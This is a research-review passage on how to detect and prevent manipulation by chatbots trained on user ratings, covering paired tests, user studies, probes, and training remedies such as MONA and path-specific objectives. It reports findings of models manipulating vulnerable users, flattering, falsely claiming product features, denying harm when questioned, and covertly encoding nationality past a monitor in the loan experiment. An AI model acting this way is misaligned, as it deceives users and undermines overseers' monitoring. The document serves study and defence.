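The main weakness of paired tests is that testers have to guess which cue matters. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot to target users whose notes mentioned red things. A test about money or anxiety would not reveal this. Developers could reduce the guesswork by searching the training data for details that predict good ratings and building pairs around those, but outsiders rarely have this data.

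Paired tests are easiest for programs that choose from a small set of messages, such as the one that sent diabetes patients messages about walking. Its developers could enter two invented patients who differed only in how far they had fallen behind and read off the probability of each message, without needing a judge. They would still have to find out how each message affects patients.

### Testing the effect on people

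In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured both what a chatbot wrote and whether it influenced people. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two thirds talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while the model had a hidden goal of winning them over to one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with some of these people, and told it not to deceive the others or invent misinformation. The remaining third read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards, people could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

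When the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained one, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. But the instructions often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with smaller changes in people's views and actions, while speaking ill of other groups was associated with larger changes in belief. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, they suggest that counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to estimate their effect.

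Compared with the cards, the model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries. So a company can't assume that a chatbot that fails to manipulate Americans about supplements will also fail to manipulate Indians about investments. Part of the model's advantage over the cards may come from the ordinary benefits of conversation.

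Asking people whether a chatbot helped them is not enough to detect manipulation. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds of people choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but people still rated the advisers as helpful. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a way to measure whether people notice manipulation separately from whether they resist it. The researchers planted manipulative messages at fixed points in a conversation, asked people to make a decision after each one, and let them flag any message they found suspicious.

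Ethics limits how realistic such experiments can be, because researchers cannot deliberately cause someone serious harm to find out whether a chatbot could. In the DeepMind study, the investments and supplements were fictitious, and participants learned about the deception afterwards through a video, a text and a compulsory quiz.

### Outcomes that take time

Dependence and loss of motivation may take weeks to appear, so detecting them requires following users for longer than one session. The most direct method is a *randomised holdout*, in which a company keeps a random group of users on an older version, or on one trained without the suspect reward, and compares the groups on an outcome the reward does not measure. Google and Facebook ran similar long comparisons for ads and notifications. Testing for emotional pressure this way requires users' consent, because the company would be giving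 some of them a system it suspects is harmful.

Dilution is also a problem for holdouts. If manipulation lowers the well-being of exploitable users by half a standard deviation, affects nobody else, and exploitable users make up 2% of all users, average well-being falls by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Detecting this at two standard errors takes about 80,000 people in each group. Among exploitable users alone, 32 in each group would be enough. A company could therefore run a much smaller trial if it used paired tests to find out whom its system targets, but it would then be deliberately recruiting vulnerable people.

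Researchers can also look for later regret. Sharma and colleagues searched conversations for remarks such as "it wasn't me" from users who had sent messages Claude wrote for them. They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. A survey some weeks later would reach more of these people, but the company would need permission to contact them and link their answers to private conversations. The survey would also miss anyone whose values the system had changed so much that they felt grateful instead of regretful.

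Researchers should test for crowding out with an experiment like Deci's, in which they remove the system and observe what people freely choose to do. A walking program could stop all its messages for a month while the phone kept counting steps. If people who had received guilt-inducing messages then walked less than people who had received neutral ones, the guilt had probably reduced their intrinsic motivation. The neutral group is essential because people may walk less after losing any kind of reminder. Participants would have to agree to being tracked after the messages stopped and to losing help they might rely on. Researchers might have to wait until afterwards to explain the study fully, because knowing its purpose could change how much people walked. They should also ask those who kept walking why they did, because some people continue out of guilt.

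Measuring well-being requires repeated questionnaires, since one conversation rarely changes how satisfied someone is with their life. The results can depend on which questions researchers ask. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their social interactions but not their emotional well-being. Because the questions are personal, researchers should obtain consent, and they should plan beforehand for answers that may reveal someone needs help.

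### The model's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search it for plans to manipulate. This works best as another paired test. Williams and colleagues compared a trained chatbot's reasoning about the same user with and without traits that suggested gullibility, and found that the chatbot gave different justifications in the two cases.

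Questioning the model afterwards was less useful. When the researchers asked the chatbot to justify harmful advice, it reliably argued that the advice was harmless. When they confronted it about treating users differently, it tended to refuse to continue or say that it had tailored its answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide to what frontier models are doing.

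### Internal activity

At each layer, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple statistical model that predicts a behaviour from these numbers. To build one for sycophancy, researchers collect sycophantic and honest answers, record the activations for each, and fit the probe to separate the two groups. If the probe also works on new answers, the activations contain information about sycophancy.

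*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses probes to find which parts of a model carry information about sycophancy. The model might not use that information, so the researchers also tested *steering*, which means changing the activations along the direction the probe found while the model writes. If its answers become more or less sycophantic, the direction influences the behaviour.

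In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a summary in the blog post *The Geometry of Yes*, activity patterns for happy, loving and calm were linked to sycophancy, and suppressing positive emotion made the model less sycophantic but harsher. A developer could check whether training on user ratings strengthens these patterns. But a stronger pattern would not prove manipulation, since a chatbot can be both warm and honest.

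Measuring how sycophantic an answer is remains harder than detecting that it is sycophantic. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that ordinary steering directions are poor at scoring sycophancy precisely, and looks for internal features that reflect its different strengths. It is also unclear which direction to monitor. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), directions for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built direction in one model and 98% as much in another. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering is not always reliable, and that earlier research attributed its success more to the examples used to find a direction than to the model.

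Even an accurate probe has trouble detecting rare behaviour. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect falsification by AI agents from a second model's activations as that model processed the agents' transcripts. Given one transcript with falsification and one without, the probe would score the falsified one higher about 98% of the time. But when set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the falsified transcripts, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught 18.9%.

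If a probe for manipulation had the same error rates on whole conversations, and 1.6% of conversations were manipulative, about 32% of its flags would be correct at the first setting and 24% at the second. The second, stricter setting would halve the false alarms but miss two thirds of the real cases that the first would catch. The probe would be more useful in a paired test, where half the messages carry the sign of vulnerability and manipulation is no longer rare.

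## Preventing manipulation during training

If training taught a system to manipulate people, the next version will probably learn the same thing unless the developer changes the training. They can change the reward, how training credits reward to actions, how far ahead the system looks, the messages it can send, or the model's general character. Researchers have hardly tested these remedies on emotional pressure, and most of the evidence comes from simulated shoppers, news feeds and toy problems.

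### Changing what counts as a good reply

The simplest remedy is to train on paid annotators' judgments instead of users' reactions. Flattery works on annotators too, but Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. It can therefore learn only tactics that work on annotators in general and can't single out the few who are easiest to exploit.

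A drawback of this remedy is that annotators follow written guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities, which is why Han and colleagues used heart reactions instead. User reactions also still have an influence if the company uses them to choose which version to release.

A company can instead keep user reactions and limit their weight. Meta's chatbot lost about 4% of its helpfulness score when hearts had a weight of 0.1 and 16% when they had a weight of 0.3, and Han and colleagues consider the lower weight a healthy balance. A simplified example shows what such a limit depends on. Suppose the reward for a reply is 0.7 times its helpfulness score plus *w* times its chance of approval. Flattering an exploitable user raises the chance of approval from 0.40 to 0.90 and lowers the helpfulness score by 0.2. Flattery then changes the reward by

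0.5*w* − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.5*w* − 0.14

This is positive once *w* exceeds 0.28, so a weight of 0.1 would prevent the flattery but 0.3 would not. If the helpfulness score falls by only 0.05 because the scoring model barely penalizes flattery, the limit on *w* drops to 0.07, and even 0.1 is too high.

Han and colleagues propose a stricter rule for future work, which is to count hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. One way to write it is:

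- reward = helpfulness + *w* × hearts, if helpfulness is at least *c*
- reward = helpfulness, otherwise

They expect this rule to allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but not when the user has just said hello. They have not reported testing it. Its weakness is that hearts still determine the ranking of replies that pass the threshold, so a useful answer with some flattery would rank above an equally useful one without any.

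The researchers filtered the reward model's training data with a small safety classifier to stop it from scoring justified refusals too low, but this barely reduced the bias. The training also penalised the chatbot for drifting too far from its original behaviour, but the chatbot still learned to say unnecessary goodbyes.

### Waiting for the outcome

Users often rate advice before they find out whether it was any good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a method that shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. Their chatbot advised simulated shoppers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. The shopper chose one product or none, then rated the service. The researchers scored the result as −1 if the product lacked something the shopper needed, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

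When the researchers trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, the ratings rose, but the shoppers' results fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a shopper wanted. When raters first learned how the purchase had turned out, the ratings and results both improved, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K. Simulations of restaurant recommendations and online course advising gave similar results. The method also improved people's satisfaction and actual outcomes in a study with human participants.

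The method works because a separate model simulates the outcome without seeing the chatbot's sales talk. The chatbot can still influence what the shopper buys, but it can't affect whether the simulated television has 8K. Simulating how a year of guilt-inducing messages affects someone's motivation would be far harder.

Liang and colleagues also define the shopper's benefit by one fixed set of preferences. This definition works for a shopper who has false beliefs about a television, but not for a patient whose preferences have changed so that they are now grateful for guilt trips.

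Another option is to reward a system for what people can later do without it. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) had people make decisions about exercise prescriptions with help from an AI. One reward counted the correct decisions people made with this help, and another counted their correct answers to later questions they answered alone. Like Deci's free period with the puzzles, the second reward measures what people do after the outside influence has stopped.

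In experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants reliably made more accurate decisions with the policy trained for accuracy than with any other kind of support. The policy trained for learning taught people significantly more than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among people who get less enjoyment from thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the learning policy had too few good ways to teach, since researchers have found hardly any kinds of AI help that improve people's skills. Rewarding the right outcome is therefore not enough if the system has no good way to achieve it.

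### Removing credit for changing the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* keeps the same reward but changes how training credits it to actions. The developer first marks part of the environment as *delicate*, meaning that its proper state is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. The paper gives political beliefs as an example, and a person's mood could be another. Training then scores each action by the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action, such as sending no message.

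In symbols, let R(a, Z) be the reward for action a when the person's delicate state is Z. Let Z_a be the state that follows action a, and Z₀ the state that follows the default action. Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest R(a, Z_a). Path-specific training looks for the highest

R(a, Z₀)

Suppose that telling a patient about the sunny weather adds three minutes to her walk without affecting her mood, while another message adds five minutes, but only by making her feel guilty. Ordinary training favours the guilt-inducing message. Path-specific training scores each message by what it would have added if her mood had stayed the same. The guilt-inducing message would have added nothing, so this training favours the weather message. Praise that gets her walking purely by cheering her up would also score nothing, because the objective removes credit for all influence through her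 mood, including influence she would welcome.

The paper illustrates the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person blocks the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. Under the ordinary reward, the best policy is to push. If the developer marks the person's position as delicate, the best policy is to take the long route, because training scores the short one as if the person were still blocking it. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route.

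Z₀ is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how a patient would have felt without a message she has already read. The researchers suggest three approximations: simulating what would happen under a policy the developer trusts, assuming a rule for how the state usually changes, or assuming that it stays the same. They tried all three in the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had simulated. Each slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Interests drifted even with random recommendations, because the simulated readers came to like whatever they saw.

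The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but critical messages could still damage a patient's self-esteem, which may not be stable. The developer must also decide what counts as delicate, find a way to measure it, and draw a correct causal diagram. Even then, experiments cannot establish the effects over several steps without further assumptions.

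### Penalising changes in preferences

A penalty can discourage changes in people even when the system gains nothing from them. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues trained a system to maximise the sum, over all steps, of

r(u_now) + ν₁ r(u_start) + ν₂ r(u_natural)

Here r(u) is the value that the items a user picked would have for someone with preferences u. The three sets of preferences are the user's current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed without the system's influence. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count. A recommender that turned a jazz fan into a conspiracy theorist could score well on the first term but would score badly on the other two.

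The researchers estimated users' natural preferences as those they would have developed if a recommender had shown them random items. They trained a neural network to predict these preferences from records of earlier choices. The users were simulated, so the researchers could compare the results with the users' true preferences. The table shows results for recommenders that planned ahead. Where there was a penalty, all three terms had equal weight.

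| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Penalty, trained on the simulated users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Penalty, trained on the network's predictions | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, as the first column shows. The large gains in the other two columns are less impressive than they look, because the researchers trained the system to raise exactly those figures. The last row is more encouraging because it relies on predictions, as a company would have to. The network overestimated the value of the recommender without a penalty, as judged by users' starting preferences, at 1.28 instead of −0.08, but it still ranked the recommenders correctly.

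A similar penalty for lowering self-esteem could stop the critical messages that path-specific training would miss, if the program could measure self-esteem. But penalties also discourage changes that people welcome. If an app leads someone who hated exercise to enjoy it, this kind of penalty counts that change against the app.

Both methods require a model of how people would have changed anyway. If patients' confidence falls by three points over the winter, a developer cannot tell how much of the fall the program caused without knowing how far confidence would have fallen with no messages. A randomly chosen group that received no messages would show the average change without them, but not the change to expect in a particular patient, which matters when a system treats each patient differently.

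Random recommendations are also a questionable model of life without a recommender. Someone without a news feed might read a newspaper or talk to her neighbours instead of reading random articles, and those activities would also change her preferences.

### Shortening the horizon

A system that counts only immediate reward has no incentive to make someone dependent on it for the sake of later visits, but it may also be bad at anything that takes time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to solve this by having an overseer do the planning. They train the system to maximise, at each step, only

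immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must not base the approval on what the action actually led to. The researchers prove that a system trained this way has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but not later states or rewards.

In one test, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its choice of words. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality did not catch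 this. When trained with MONA, the model made decisions that did not depend on nationality and were about as accurate as possible without it.

The problem returned when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used its result as the approval, and the system again learned to convey nationality through tone. MONA's approach therefore conflicts with that of Liang and colleagues, who improved their chatbot by showing raters the outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues think judging actions with foresight will be safer for future systems whose plans people cannot follow. Hindsight seems better for preventing flattery within a single reply, since Farquhar and colleagues say MONA cannot fix sycophancy.

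Removing the long-term incentive would not prevent a guilt trip that gets someone walking the same afternoon. The system might also learn to impress the overseer, for example by making a manipulative message look useful. Developers would restore the long-term incentive if they chose between versions of the system by how many users return.

MONA can also make a system less useful, because the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

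### Limiting what the system can send

Restricting a program to a fixed list of messages gives unusually firm protection, because no reward can train it to send any other message. A language model writes its own messages, but a developer could check each claim in a message against the data before sending it.

Checking that a chatbot's messages are true would not stop it from sending them at hurtful times or applying emotional pressure without making false claims. Yue and colleagues suggest that chatbots with a goal to pursue may avoid explicit attempts to distort people's thinking and instead control their emotions more covertly. Designers could also ask patients beforehand which true messages they would object to, and in what circumstances.

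Developers can also train a system without letting it experiment on people as it learns. Buçinca and colleagues first gave 142 people randomly chosen help of four kinds, including explanations without a recommendation and help on request. They then trained their policies on the records (*offline reinforcement learning*) and checked how each policy would behave before anyone used it. They found, for instance, that people who enjoy thinking more were over twice as likely to ask for optional help as those who enjoy it less, who seldom asked. The same kind of inspection might reveal that a fitness program had learned to send hurtful comparisons to people who live alone.

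This works well for a short list of harmless options. But collecting the records means sending people options at random, so if the list includes harsh messages, real people will receive them. Learning from records also doesn't correct a bad reward, since a model can learn flattery from old thumbs-up ratings just as it can from new ones. And a developer cannot look up what a language model would write to every possible user.

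### Training on written principles

Developers can try to give a model a character that avoids manipulation, rather than blocking particular messages. They write principles for how it should behave, then train it with examples and with judgements of how well its replies follow them. This assumes the model will apply the principles in situations the training did not cover.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) rules out using its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document also commits the company to optimising replies for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment directly addresses the incentive to keep people talking, but OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and outsiders cannot easily check what the company trains for. OpenAI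 also treats avoiding sycophancy as a default that users and developers can override.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the document, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training may also accidentally teach the opposite of a principle, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the document and reports broad improvement over time, a little of which comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests use only a few examples to cover as many rules as possible, so they would probably miss manipulation aimed at a small group of users.

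Anthropic trains its Claude models on a similar document, which it calls a constitution. Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations comes closest to measuring how well Claude adheres to it. Claude showed severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. That rate is low, but the study did not compare Claude with a version trained without the constitution, so it cannot establish how much the constitution helped.

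An operator's instructions can also strengthen or weaken a chatbot's principles. Yue and colleagues found that telling DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 to provide complete information and respect users' autonomy tended to reduce the most harmful tactics. Telling them to pursue goals such as steering the user's choice or prolonging the conversation raised scores for encouraging dependence by 0.70 points out of ten and for emotional blackmail by 0.36. These changes are modest, and some models resist such instructions much better, as GPT-6.1-sol did in Jiang and colleagues' customer service tests.

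Williams and colleagues found that later training on a bad reward can undo a model's good behaviour, even when the training data is filtered using a list of written principles. Principles therefore have to affect the reward throughout training. They can also cause problems themselves. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a strong character may pursue manipulative strategies that its reward training never encouraged.

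### Whether manipulation can be ruled out

Some narrow guarantees are possible. A program limited to four fixed messages cannot send any others. Path-specific training and MONA provably remove certain incentives if the causal diagram is correct. But a system without an incentive to manipulate people can still do so by accident or by copying human text.

A general guarantee against manipulation would require a definition of unacceptable influence that covers every situation, knowledge of how each person would have developed without the system, and evidence that the trained system will pursue its objective faithfully with people it has never met. Carroll and colleagues found in 2024 that defining unacceptable influence is a problem even when the designer knows exactly what people want in every state.

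They say that a policy influences someone if the person's cognitive states, θ, develop differently from how they would have if the system did nothing:

P(θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₁, θ₂, … | doing nothing)

Forbidding any such difference would rule out manipulation, but also useful influence such as teaching.

A less drastic guarantee allows influence if every version of the person considers the policy at least as good as no system:

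EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total value of the results, as judged by the person in state θ. Carroll and colleagues call policies that pass this test *unambiguously desirable*. The table applies the test to an invented patient who could end up in any of three states.

| State of the patient | No messages | Reminders | Guilt-inducing messages |
|---|---|---|---|
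| In March, before any messages | 0 | +2 | −5 |
| In June, grateful for the guilt | 0 | +1 | +6 |
| In June, annoyed by all messages | 0 | −1 | −8 |

If only the first two states are possible, the test gives a sensible result. Reminders pass, and the guilt-inducing messages fail because the patient in March objects to them, even if she might later be grateful. But if she could also become annoyed by all messages, reminders fail too, and the program can't send any messages. The test doesn't account for how likely that state is, so even a remote possibility is enough to block a useful program.

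Each of the other seven objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare can select a policy that some version of the person would consider worse than having no system. A designer must therefore accept either that risk or a system that may do very little. Comparing eight objectives doesn't prove that no better one exists, but the researchers have another reason to doubt that a formula could settle the matter, which is that good and bad influence can have the same mathematical description. Bob at first objects to conspiracy theories and then comes to want them, which seems like manipulation. If he had instead objected to cooking lessons and come to love them, the mathematics could be identical, and most people would be pleased for him. Somebody therefore has to make a value judgement about which changes are acceptable.

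One possible improvement is to ask people how they are willing to be influenced. The model that Carroll and colleagues use cannot represent such wishes directly, and they suggest extending it. A patient could then tell the program in January that it may nag her but must not shame her. This would give the program a clearer limit than any guess about her preferences. It would still need a way to handle a request from her for harsher messages in June, after months of its influence.

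Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer is trying to serve the user, but companies often gain from influence that users would reject. If doing nothing is the only policy that passes their test, they suggest asking whether to build the system at all.
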